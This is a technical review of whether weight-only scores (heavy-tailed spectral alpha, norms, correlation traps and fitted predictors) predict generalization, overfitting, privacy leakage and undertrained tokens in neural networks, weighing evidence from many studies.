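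The study included a measure based on the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, but not alpha. Like stable rank, this ratio ignores the scale of the weights and is low when a few directions dominate a layer. Low values went with small generalization gaps when only the learning rate (tau 0.74), weight decay (0.67), batch size (0.56), dropout (0.35) or optimizer (0.33) varied. The relation almost disappeared when width varied and reversed when depth varied (−0.90). Researchers with no stake in HT-SR had found that a scale-free measure could work for most training settings and fail badly across depths before anyone tested alpha in such a population.

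### Averages and worst cases

A measure with a low average error can still fail completely in some situations. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time in nine situations and always wrong in a tenth, its average error is only 14.5 per cent. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory of generalization should be judged by its worst result, because it should still hold when networks have an extra layer.

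The study trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different depths, widths, learning rates and amounts of training data. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one respect, with ten random starts for each, giving 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure ranks the two networks' generalization gaps in the wrong order. The study excluded differences too small to distinguish from noise and weighted the remaining pairs by the size of the difference.

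All 24 measures failed the test. For each one, the researchers found at least one pair of configurations in which it was wrong every time. The failures varied with the setting:

- Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms instead grew with the amount of data, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
- Changes in depth defeated most measures in many comparisons.
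- Changes in width hardly affected the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons survived the removal of noise, and every measure did badly on at least some of those.
- When the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did better than the others.

On average, the product of spectral norms again did poorly and the path norm did well. But for changes in depth on CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that worked. Both studies used small image classifiers, but the two populations differed in several ways. For example, most of the networks in the 2019 study used dropout, and none in the 2020 study did.

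The worst-case standard is stricter than many users need, because one bad comparison among thousands disqualifies a measure that works in almost all the others. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the error that each measure stays below in 90 per cent of comparisons. However, someone who has only the weights often cannot tell which settings differ between two models, and so cannot tell whether their comparison falls within that 90 per cent.

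*Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile, using networks such as DenseNet121 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues report a more optimistic result in *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021). They compared only measures that can be computed for a single layer, and report some that remained effective across architectures, datasets, training settings and stages of training. They also released their collection of trained networks, GenProb.

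### Alpha in the contest models

The 2019 study led to a contest at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, in which entrants had to predict generalization. Jiang and Dziugaite were among the organisers. Martin and Mahoney used the roughly 150 networks that the organisers had released to investigate why weighted alpha had worked in their own surveys, rather than to propose a contest entry.

The networks came in two sets. Task 1 had 96 VGG-like classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with four to nine layers. Task 2 had 54 Network-in-Network classifiers trained on SVHN, with seven, ten or thirteen layers. Martin and Mahoney divided them into ten groups, six in Task 1 and four in Task 2. (These counts follow their tables; their text gives four and three.) All models in a group have the same depth and differ in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

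The table shows Kendall's tau between each score and test accuracy, averaged over the groups. HT-SR predicts a negative tau for alpha, and the usual reading of the bounds predicts a negative tau for the norms.

| Score | Task 1, six groups | Task 2, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| KS distance of the power-law fit | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 | −0.57 |
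| Weighted alpha | 0.11 | −0.53 |

At fixed depth, more accurate models had lower alphas in all ten groups, with tau between −0.10 and −0.87. If alpha were unrelated to accuracy and the groups were independent, all ten results would fall in the predicted direction about once in 1,024 tries. Because HT-SR had predicted the direction in advance, this is stronger evidence for plain alpha than anything in the survey of published models, where plain alpha did worse than weighted alpha. The spectral norm rose with accuracy in every group, though negligibly in one (0.01). Jiang and colleagues found the same when they varied settings at fixed depth.

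Alpha was useful here even though the power law often fitted badly. Martin and Mahoney report that many of the contest models had much larger exponents than expected, and spectra without a clear straight section on logarithmic axes. In Task 2, the KS distance correlated with accuracy slightly better than alpha did. In Task 1, its correlation was much weaker and had the wrong sign in two of the six groups.

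This evidence is limited because very few settings varied within each group. Smaller batches can produce both heavier tails and better accuracy, as in the miniature AlexNet, so alpha might only reflect the batch size. One group provides a partial check because its networks all used batches of 1,024 and differed only in dropout and weight decay. Alpha put 14 of the 15 pairs in that group in the expected order, but the group has only six models, and alpha could be reflecting dropout instead.

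A calculation like Ψ would show which settings produce the correlation. Martin and Mahoney chose not to use the contest's causal measure because they wanted to look for opposing trends that a single summary would hide. Their analysis therefore controls for depth but not for the other settings, and it does not show how much information alpha adds for someone who already knows how each network was trained.

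### Simpson's paradox

When Martin and Mahoney pooled all the depths in Task 2, both trends reversed, so that better models had higher alphas and smaller spectral norms. In Task 1, pooling reversed neither trend.

The reversal in Task 2 is an example of Simpson's paradox, which can arise whenever groups differ in both the score and the outcome. The four invented models below show how it works.

| Model | Test accuracy | Alpha | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
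|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, better | 80% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Shallow, worse | 78% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Deep, better | 90% | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Deep, worse | 88% | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Within each depth, the more accurate model has the lower alpha and the larger spectral norm. But the deep models are more accurate than the shallow ones and also have higher alphas, so the more accurate model has the higher alpha in the four of six pairs that combine a shallow model with a deep one. Tau between alpha and accuracy is therefore −1 within each depth and (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, when all four models are pooled. Tau between the spectral norm and accuracy is 1 within each depth and −0.33 when pooled.

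Both correlations are valid, but they apply to different comparisons. The trend at fixed depth is the relevant one when choosing a dropout rate for a settled design. Comparing a seven-layer network with a thirteen-layer one requires the trend across depths, although it might be better to ignore alpha and consider which design is usually more accurate.

Martin and Mahoney expect scale metrics such as the spectral norm to capture coarse differences in architecture, and shape metrics such as alpha to capture the finer effects of training settings. Their data support the claim about shape metrics well. The claim about scale metrics depends on Task 2, which has only three depths, so the pooled trend reflects the positions of three clusters of models. In Task 1, which covers four depths, the pooled spectral norm still rises with accuracy, the opposite of what the bounds suggest. The best independent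 support for the claim about scale metrics comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose depth-adjusted spectral norm fell along with the generalization gap as networks became deeper.

### Whether weighted alpha repairs the reversal

Martin and Mahoney argue that the two factors in weighted alpha, alpha and the log spectral norm, correct for each other's faults, and that this probably explains the score's success on published models. In the invented example, the deep models have higher alphas than the shallow models but much smaller norms, so their products are lower and weighted alpha ranks all four models correctly. In Task 2, weighted alpha similarly fell as the contest models' accuracy rose, both within the groups and across the pooled models.

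The formula does not guarantee this result. At fixed depth, a better model tends to have a lower alpha, which reduces the product, and a larger spectral norm, which increases it, so the outcome depends on which factor changes more. If the better shallow model in the example had a log spectral norm of 3.2 instead of 2.2, its weighted alpha would be 6.4 and it would rank below the worse one.

That is roughly what happened in Task 1. Plain alpha had an average tau of −0.41, but weighted alpha had 0.11, slightly in the wrong direction. In four of the six groups, weighted alpha's tau was between −0.06 and 0, so it gave practically no information about accuracy. In one group of five-layer networks its tau was 0.70, so the model with the better score was usually the less accurate one. Even in Task 2, where the combination removed the reversal, weighted alpha did a little worse than plain alpha within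 the groups (−0.53 against −0.63).

Martin and Mahoney state that they introduced plain alpha and the KS distance as whole-model scores after a preliminary look at these data, and they deliberately searched for reversals. Weighted alpha was older, so they did not design it to fit the contest models, but they devised the explanation for its success after seeing them. They also plot the pooled trends without giving correlation coefficients, which makes it hard to judge how much weighted alpha improves those trends.

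Only one set of models, with three depths, therefore supports the claim that weighted alpha repairs the paradox. The other set had no reversal to repair, and multiplying by the norm removed most of the information in alpha. A fair test would choose the score and the groups in advance and train new networks with many depths. Until someone does that, plain alpha is the better choice for comparing training runs of one design, and neither score has been reliable across designs.

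### Transformers, and test error as the target

All of these populations consisted of small image classifiers. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The paper appeared at the KDD conference in 2023 as *Test accuracy vs. generalization gap*. Martin and Mahoney are among its authors, so it is not an independent test of HT-SR.

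Yang and colleagues trained 360 Transformers on WMT14, a collection of translated texts, varying the amount of training data, model size and training settings. They also examined 51 pretrained models from eight families, including BERT, GPT2 and ALBERT. Of the 28 scores they compared, 16 need no data. Two of those 16 measure the distance from the initial weights, which users of published models rarely have.

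They used test error, or an equivalent such as translation quality, as the target instead of the generalization gap, because the two can rank language models differently. Even when the training errors are known, a score that ranks the gaps perfectly may not show which model has the lower test error. Suppose model A has a training error of 10 per cent and model B has 15 per cent, and the score correctly ranks A's gap as the larger. If the gaps are 8 and 6 points, the test errors are 18 and 21 per cent, and A is better. If the gaps are 14 and 6 points, the test errors are 24 and 21 per cent, and B is better. The score gives the order of the gaps but not their sizes, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

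This problem arose in practice among the trained Transformers, where scores that correlated with the generalization gap often ranked models in the opposite order of their test errors. Measures based on margins, or on how much random changes to the weights harm performance, predicted the gap well, but none predicted test error satisfactorily. This limits how far the 2019 and 2020 results apply to language models, since the networks in those studies had almost no training error, which made the gap nearly equal to the test error.

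Yang and colleagues conclude that shape metrics consistently predict model quality better than scale metrics "when applied appropriately". They tested this in three situations: models with the best available settings, one model at successive stages of training, and one model trained with different settings. They also repeated the analysis on other text datasets and with both common rank correlations. This evidence is broader than that from the contest models, and it covers the kind of model whose training data users are least likely to have.

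The distinction between shape and scale is not strict, though. Besides a power law, Yang and colleagues fitted an exponential and a truncated power law. The truncated power law's density is proportional to x^(−β)e^(−λx), where x is an eigenvalue, β sets the slope and λ sets how soon the tail is cut off. They classify λ as a shape metric, but it also depends on scale, since multiplying all the weights by 10 divides λ by 100. A good result for λ would therefore show that the spectrum contains useful information, but not that scale is irrelevant.

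The truncated law did give more robust fits than the pure power law for models with poor training settings, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that many tails bend downwards. In these fits, Yang and colleagues also placed the start of the tail at the peak of the spectrum instead of searching for it, which was faster and gave more stable results. The truncated law also adds to the number of scores, which raises the chance that at least one does well in any given comparison, so a user has to choose one in advance.

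Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no score computed without data can correlate with test error universally. The same weights can have a low error on one test set and a high error on another, while every data-free score stays the same. They expect such scores to work only within certain classes of models, such as models from different stages of a single training run.

### Predictors fitted to example models

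Alpha and the norms use formulas chosen on theoretical grounds. A second program can instead learn the relation between weights and accuracy from examples. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks for this purpose, 30,000 on each of four image datasets. Each network had only 4,970 parameters. The networks differed in seven settings, including the optimizer, learning rate, dropout and the share of the training data they used.

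Unterthiner and colleagues described each network with 56 numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights and of the offsets in each of its four layers. They then fitted gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, to 15,000 networks per dataset and tested the result on the others. The table gives R² for the test networks.

| Information given to the predictor | R² across the four datasets |
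|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer (56 numbers) | 0.984 to 0.993 |
| All 4,970 weights and offsets | 0.970 to 0.989 |
| Euclidean norm of each layer (8 numbers) | 0.960 to 0.983 |
| The seven training settings | 0.918 to 0.935 |
| Learning rate alone | 0.015 to 0.035 |

These results answer one doubt about the contest analysis, at least for small networks. The weights predicted accuracy better than the training settings did, so they contained information beyond those settings. The norms also did very well once the predictor could treat each layer differently, whereas a fixed formula averages the layers and treats a large norm as always good or always bad.

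The R² values are high partly because many of the networks had failed to learn and were no better than chance, so a predictor could account for much of the variation by separating failures from successes. For some optimizers on CIFAR-10, the largest offset in the last layer was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in all the others. WeightWatcher ignores offsets, so it would miss this difference. The networks were also too small to overfit, so their training and test accuracies were nearly equal. The predictor learned to recognise successful training, which is a different task from distinguishing a network that generalizes from one that has memorised its data.

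Without refitting, the predictors could rank networks trained on a dataset that was not used to fit them. Tau between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 on the original dataset. The predicted accuracies were often far off, because an accuracy that is excellent on CIFAR-10 is poor on handwritten digits.

Predictors transferred less well to a larger architecture. Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor fitted to their small networks to 216 ResNets, 72 at each of three widths. Because a ResNet has many more layers, most of the 56 statistics no longer matched, so they used only the 14 from the final layer. Tau between predicted and actual test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths, whereas tau between training and test accuracy was 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64. The predictions matched training accuracy slightly better than test accuracy,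 which suggests that the predictor was mainly estimating how well the networks had fitted their training data.

The predictor also depends on the scale of the weights and offsets. Multiplying them all by 0.1 or 0.001 changed its predictions by more than 11 percentage points on average, while multiplying by 2, 10 or 100 changed them by less than 5. Unterthiner and colleagues treat this rescaling as harmless to accuracy, but that is strictly true only for ReLU networks without offsets.

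The main practical obstacle is that the predictor must be fitted to labelled examples, meaning trained networks whose accuracy is already known. It needs no data to score a new network, but its makers needed training and test data to produce and label the examples. It is also most reliable for networks like those examples. Training thousands of examples is practical when each network has 5,000 weights, but not when each has billions. The nearest-neighbour method of Zhang and colleagues avoids this training by using published models with known scores, but it has the shared-ancestry problem described earlier. Unterthiner and colleagues reduced a similar risk by training only one network per combination of settings, so that near-copies could not appear in both the fitting and the test data.

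*A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022) extends the method to a large network that starts with weights pretrained on ImageNet. It extracts features from the weights during the first few training epochs (passes through the data) and uses them to predict the final accuracy. This suits a developer who trains many similar models and wants to stop the unpromising ones early, because the developer's finished runs supply the labelled examples.

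## Tests on undertrained, overfitted and corrupted networks

Testing a fault detector requires networks whose condition is already known. The surveys of published models lacked such networks, and largely inferred that GPT and the high-alpha layers of ResNet20 were faulty. A better test uses networks whose faults were created on purpose, for example by training on wrong labels, or confirmed without using the detector's score.

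A detector's hit rate is the share of faulty networks that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound networks that it flags. If 1 per cent of networks are faulty, a detector with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would flag 11 sound networks for every faulty one. There have been few controlled tests of weight-based scores, and most report correlations instead of these rates.

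### Wrong labels in the training data

Label noise is an easy fault to control. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained small networks on MNIST digits after replacing a share of the training labels, but none of the test labels, with random ones. He trained three networks at each of 21 shares, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. He then estimated alpha with the Hill estimator from the largest tenth of the eigenvalues in one layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs.

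In a second experiment, all the labels were correct and only the training settings varied. Loftus trained three networks for each of 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. The table shows how well each measure predicted test accuracy in the two experiments, using leave-one-out R², which tests a fitted predictor on cases left out of the fit. A value below 0 means always guessing the average would have worked better. Effective rank is a count of the directions that share a layer's strength, computed from the entropy of the eigenvalues.

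| Measure | Label noise varies | Settings vary |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha of the chosen layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the chosen layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Frobenius norm of the best single layer | 0.149 | – |
| Euclidean norm of all weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Sum of Frobenius norms | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Largest spectral norm | below 0 | 0.103 |

Alpha predicted accuracy almost perfectly when only label noise caused the differences, but poorly when the settings varied. In that second experiment, two simple norms did slightly better. Accuracy there ranged only from 91.1 to 98.6 per cent, which makes prediction harder, but Loftus found that alpha also predicted poorly on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7 to 78.8 per cent. Alpha had done better on the contest models, but only among networks of equal depth. Loftus varied depth and width along with the other settings, so opposing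 trends may have cancelled out.

The label-noise result is favourable in some respects. Each of its 21 points is an average over three networks, so a user with only one network would get a noisier estimate. The choice of layer also helped. Loftus recommends the layer that compresses its input most and still has about 50 eigenvalues or more, but the next layer, from 256 to 128, compresses by the same factor of two, so this rule does not decide between them. In a similar experiment with ResNet18, the best predictor was the effective rank of a middle layer, not alpha. The norms may look worse than they are, because a straight-line fit would miss a norm that first rose and then fell with noise. Unterthiner and colleagues found norms highly informative when a flexible predictor could treat each layer separately.

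Loftus found that memorising random labels raised alpha, whereas HT-SR associates overfitting with an alpha below 2. The networks compared had all reached more than 99 per cent training accuracy, on either correct or entirely random labels. In the first layer, alpha was 2.1 with correct labels and 3.5 with random ones. Both values lie in the range for well-trained layers, although the network with random labels had a test accuracy of 9.9 per cent, no better than guessing. In a convolutional network, alpha in the large fully connected layer was 2.1 with correct labels and 6.1 with random ones, a value HT-SR associates with undertraining. The thresholds apply only roughly to Hill estimates, but memorisation clearly made the tail lighter.

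Loftus's explanation is that a rule shared by many examples needs only a few strong directions, whereas unrelated labels force the network to spread its changes over many. In the first layer, 6.4 per cent of the eigenvalues lay beyond the original random bulk after training on correct labels, compared with 76 per cent after training on random ones.

Loftus also built a detector by fitting a line to networks with five known noise levels. He applied it to CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by human annotators, who made real mistakes. The detector estimated no noise for the clean labels. For label sets with about 9 and 40 per cent noise, its estimates were off by 3 and 9 percentage points. The result is promising because human mistakes are less random than the noise used for calibration, but one clean set and two noisy ones are too few to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Loftus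 does not report how many of the networks with correct labels and varied settings the detector would have flagged, which would have been a natural test for false alarms.

The detector also needs calibration networks with a similar design and training recipe, so it suits a developer who trains the same kind of network on many datasets and wants to know which labels to check. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar model could not tell whether a high alpha came from wrong labels or from the learning rate.

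Another possible use is early stopping, which means ending training before the network starts to fit noise. Developers normally choose the stopping point with a held-out validation set. Loftus reports that Meng and Yao (2023) studied how the difficulty of a classification task moves layer spectra between light-tailed and heavy-tailed phases, and proposed stopping criteria based on the spectrum. Loftus suggests watching for when the tail begins to lighten. One could judge such a rule by comparing test accuracy at its stopping point with test accuracy at the point chosen with a validation set. Loftus does not make this comparison for alpha.

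### Grokking and the later collapse

A network can also overfit correct data. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new examples for a long time before improving sharply on them. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, continued training well past that improvement. They trained a network with three weight matrices on 1,000 MNIST digits, without weight decay and with initial weights eight times the usual size. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps. By ten million steps it had fallen to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking.

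In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) reproduced the collapse in a small transformer that learned modular addition, finding the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number. They describe accuracy in both networks as falling back to chance, but guessing among ten digits gives 10 per cent, not 50, and the addition network still averaged 68 per cent during its collapse. Their *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) added a GPT2-style network that had to combine pairs of invented facts.

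The table shows alpha and the number of correlation traps across these phases. Correlation traps are the eigenvalues that remain beyond the random bulk after WeightWatcher shuffles all the weights in a layer. Values for the addition network are averages over its layers or checkpoints.

| Network and measure | Before grokking | Peak accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, alpha in layer 1 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
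| MNIST, alpha in layer 2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, traps in layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| MNIST, traps in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST with weight decay, traps in layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST with weight decay, traps in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition, traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Modular addition, test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |

On MNIST, alpha fell below 2 during the collapse, as HT-SR predicts for overfitting. But the average at peak accuracy was 2.9, well above the supposedly ideal value of 2. Before grokking, when the network still classified new digits badly, neither layer's average exceeded 6, so the usual threshold for undertraining would probably have missed the problem. The value of 0.9 is also odd, because the closed formula for alpha always gives more than 1. A fit with an upper limit can go lower, however.

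Prakash and Martin changed their account of when alpha falls below 2. In the 2025 paper, they describe the fall as an early warning that precedes the loss of accuracy. In the extended version, they place it just after the loss and demote alpha to a secondary signal. In the addition network, alpha rose during the collapse, going from about 2 at peak accuracy to 3.1 in one example layer. A rule that flags values below 2 would have missed this case.

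Traps did better, since they were absent or nearly absent before the collapse in all three tasks and became numerous during it. In the GPT2-style network, they appeared at about the point where the test loss was lowest, which is when a developer would want to stop training. The false-alarm results are inconsistent. A table in the 2025 paper lists one trap in each MNIST layer at peak accuracy, but its text and another table report none, as do the later papers.

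The main weakness of this test is that the collapsed networks had also trained far longer than the sound ones. On MNIST, anything that changes between the millionth and the ten-millionth step would separate the two groups, even the step count. The run with weight decay comes closest to a control, because it lasted as long and kept its test accuracy near the peak. It still developed two traps in the first layer and one in the second. Prakash and Martin interpret the smaller number of traps as a sign of milder damage, but if that network counts as sound, the traps are false alarms. The second layer had one trap in both runs, although the damage differed greatly.

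### What a correlation trap detects

A correlation trap survives shuffling, so despite its name it reflects unusual weight values. Prakash and Martin prove that a single huge weight is enough to cause one. If a column of W contains a weight of size a, the column's squared length is at least a², so the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/N is at least a²/N. In the 1,024 by 256 example, the bulk ends at 2.25 when the other weights have unit variance. Since 48²/1,024 = 2.25, any weight larger than 48 guarantees an eigenvalue beyond the bulk edge, wherever the shuffle puts that weight.

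The collapsed MNIST network contained such extremes, including a first-layer weight of about −14.8. PyTorch's default starting range, multiplied by eight, is about −0.29 to 0.29. A user could find this weight by sorting the layer's entries, without computing eigenvalues. The largest absolute weight divided by the standard deviation would be an obvious baseline, but Prakash and Martin do not report how well it detects the collapse.

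Prakash and Martin compared their scores with the Euclidean norm of all the weights. Without weight decay, the norm grew throughout training, so it gave no natural threshold for separating learning from overfitting. A trap count is easier to interpret because it starts at zero. In another control, they changed the overall scale of the weights and found that traps still appeared only in the collapse. Multiplying every weight by a constant moves the eigenvalues and the fitted edge together, so the count should not change. This rules out overall scale as an explanation, but a few large weights could still account for the signal.

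Some evidence suggests that the large weights encode training examples. In the collapsed MNIST network, the first layer responded most strongly to an input pattern that looked like the digit 8, whereas at peak accuracy the pattern had been a smooth ring. This change makes memorisation plausible, but it does not show that the traps caused the errors.

Prakash and Martin tested the role of traps more directly by replacing individual traps with random vectors and measuring the change in test accuracy. For most traps, this lowered accuracy further or made little difference, though it occasionally improved accuracy slightly. If traps generally caused the collapse, removing them should generally have raised accuracy. The results suggest instead that the network's accuracy had come to depend on many of them, even though they developed along with the overfitting.

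Prakash and Martin call a trap harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, and benign if accuracy hardly changes. A trap would therefore count as harmful even if replacing it lowers accuracy. They also propose finding influential traps without test data, by feeding the network random inputs before and after each replacement and measuring how much its outputs change. Among traps in the same network, this measure closely followed the effect on test accuracy. However, it requires running the model and doesn't show whether a trap helps or hurts accuracy.

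Prakash and Martin also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They accept that the traps do not establish harmful overfitting. Nobody had independently shown that either model was overfitted, so the traps cannot be counted as hits or false alarms.

### Privacy leakage

Overfitting can also expose private data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. This matters when a hospital or a secure research facility wants to release a model trained on confidential records. Strong attacks take a lot of computation to run as a check, because the auditor has to train many similar models for comparison.

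In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) tested whether WeightWatcher scores could replace some of that work. They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a dataset of numerical tables. Each set covered 11 combinations of depth and width, two learning rates and two levels of weight decay. They attacked each network with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), using 64 comparison models.

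The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and two measures of leakage. Overall success is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Strict success is the share of training records the attack identifies while wrongly flagging only one outside record in 1,000. The last column treats networks with strict success above 1.5 per cent as high-risk and shows how often a score would rank a high-risk network above a low-risk one, where 0.5 is chance. Each cell lists CIFAR-10 first and Volkert second.

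| Score | Overall success | Strict success | High-risk ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | −0.08 / 0.61 | −0.36 / −0.37 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| Log alpha-norm | −0.50 / 0.10 | −0.55 / −0.41 | 0.79 / 0.70 |
| Log spectral norm | −0.55 / −0.27 | −0.45 / −0.18 | – |
| Stable rank | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.02 / −0.44 | 0.67 / 0.29 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.04 / −0.34 | 0.47 / 0.79 |

Stable rank has the highest correlation in the table, but it may mainly reflect the size of the layers, as Preen and Smith acknowledge. A random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, or 128 for a layer of 512 units and 1,024 for a layer of 4,096. Preen and Smith do not compare stable rank with width or the number of weights, so it is unclear whether the spectrum adds anything to the layer sizes the auditor already knows.

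Alpha separated the high-risk networks moderately well on both datasets, with the riskier network having the lower alpha in about three of four pairs. A network could therefore improve by HT-SR's standard while becoming less safe to release. On Volkert, networks with a higher alpha also tended to have higher overall attack success but lower strict success, so which networks look risky depends on the kind of attack the auditor is worried about.

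At a ranking accuracy of 0.75, the hit rate depends on the chosen threshold, and any threshold leaves many errors. The networks also differed in depth, and depth differences reversed the meaning of alpha in one of the contest datasets. Preen and Smith pooled all the designs, fitted their combined predictors to all 44 networks in each dataset, and did not test them on new networks. The scores might help an auditor decide which models to attack first, but the results do not justify releasing a model without attacking it.

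### Lower alpha in worse language models

A large study of undertrained and overfitted language models came from research on when to replace LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales the signals passing between a transformer's layers. The replacement, Dynamic Tanh, is a smooth function that keeps each signal within fixed bounds. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT2-style models with each component, at five sizes and on different amounts of text, for 5,000 steps. Bounding the signals limits what a network can memorise, which helps when there is little data and may hinder learning when there is more.

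Verma measured the alphas with WeightWatcher. Each pair in the table gives the mean alpha with LayerNorm, then with bounding. The loss change is how much bounding changed the validation loss, and a positive number means a worse model.

| Parameters | Alpha, 1M tokens | Loss change | Alpha, 118M tokens | Loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 5.37 → 3.14 | −27.3% | 4.18 → 2.76 | +18.8% |
| 124M | 5.42 → 3.77 | −9.6% | 4.27 → 3.25 | +12.8% |
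| 354M | 5.06 → 4.30 | +4.3% | 4.14 → 3.71 | +13.4% |
| 1.3B | 6.29 → 5.66 | +2.1% | 5.24 → 4.59 | +10.4% |
| 3.78B | 6.02 → 6.05 | +1.7% | 5.44 → 4.04 | +27.9% |

With 118 million tokens, the worse model had the better alpha in all five pairs. With one million, the better model had the better alpha in three of five, though one of those three depended on a difference of only 0.03. The alphas come from one training run per model and the losses from three, but the result for the larger dataset is too consistent for that to matter much. At 3.78 billion parameters, bounding raised the share of layers with an alpha below 6 from 63.6 to 92.2 per cent, but the loss was 27.9 per cent worse.

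A simple measure, the total Frobenius norm, was not much better. Verma measured it for the three smaller model sizes trained on 118 million tokens. Assuming that a smaller norm means a better model led to the right choice at 64 million parameters and the wrong choice at the other two sizes.

Alpha probably failed because bounding changes the spectrum directly. Bounding reduced the number of directions in the signals by 43 to 61 per cent and slightly lowered the effective rank of the weights. Verma concludes that bounding can impose structure on the weights without the learning that would normally produce it. A user comparing two models with different components therefore could not tell whether a lower alpha came from better training or from the design.

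Alpha matches expectations better when the design stays the same. In all ten comparisons of the same design and size, it was lower with 118 million tokens than with one million. For the smallest model with LayerNorm, the additional text reduced the validation loss from 9.38 to 3.63. Among the LayerNorm models trained on the larger dataset, 9 to 12 per cent of layers had an alpha of 6 or more at the three smaller sizes, compared with 31 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters and 36 per cent at 3.78 billion. The largest models had the least text per parameter, so this pattern is consistent with high alphas indicating undertraining. But width and learning rate also changed with size, and either could have affected alpha.

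The same data count against the rule for overfitting. The smallest LayerNorm model had memorised its one million tokens, with a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38, yet its mean alpha was 5.37. Alpha also stayed well above 2 in the networks trained on random labels. Of these cases of severe overfitting, only the MNIST collapse produced the low alphas that HT-SR predicts. An alpha above 2 therefore does not rule out overfitting, though a value below 2 may identify one type of it.

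### Undertrained tokens

The most clearly successful weight-based detector uses a much simpler score. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and its embedding layer stores a row of numbers for each token. Developers often choose the vocabulary using different text from what they train the model on, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. When a prompt contains one of these tokens, the model may produce nonsense. The best-known such token is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

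Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for these tokens by measuring the length (Euclidean norm) of each row. In models with separate input and output embeddings, only weight decay changes the input row of a token that never appears in the training text, and it shrinks the row towards zero. Without weight decay, the row stays at its starting length, which is usually small. Undertrained tokens should therefore have short rows.

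Row length is less suitable for models that use the same embeddings for input and output. Each training step lowers the probability of every token except the correct one, which pushes the rows of unused tokens in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo start from tokens known to be unused and look for other rows that point the same way.

The method was tested on OLMo v1.7, a language model with public training data. Row length correlated strongly with how often a token had appeared in training, across the whole range of frequencies. A behavioural test used prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token with high probability. A token counted as faulty if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on every prompt.

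Of the 49,575 tokens tested, 191 were faulty by this definition. The method flagged the 2 per cent of tokens with the most suspicious rows, 993 in all. These included 175 of the 191 faulty tokens (178 in a separate table), or 92 per cent. The other 818 were false alarms, or 1.7 per cent of the sound tokens. Although 18 per cent of the flagged tokens were faulty, a low share, catching all 191 would have raised it only to 19 per cent, because the method always flags a fixed share of the vocabulary. Of the 48,582 unflagged tokens, only 16 were faulty.

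The number of confirmed tokens varied widely among models. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 of 993 candidates in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers had built the vocabulary from the model's own training data, and 2,450 of 2,966 in Qwen1.5 32B. Flagged tokens are therefore only candidates until someone confirms them with prompts, which takes little work because the list is short.

Row length works here because training directly affects each row and the analyst compares rows within one matrix. A score for the whole layer would hide the fault, since the layer's squared Frobenius norm would fall by less than 0.4 per cent even if all 191 faulty rows in OLMo shrank from average length to zero. The result supports using a norm to find this fault, but it provides little evidence about whether a norm can find an undertrained layer among others of different shapes and functions.

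### Corrupted weights

None of these studies tested networks with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) or networks damaged by quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) or memory errors. They therefore give no hit rates or false-alarm rates for alpha, norms or traps on corrupted weights.
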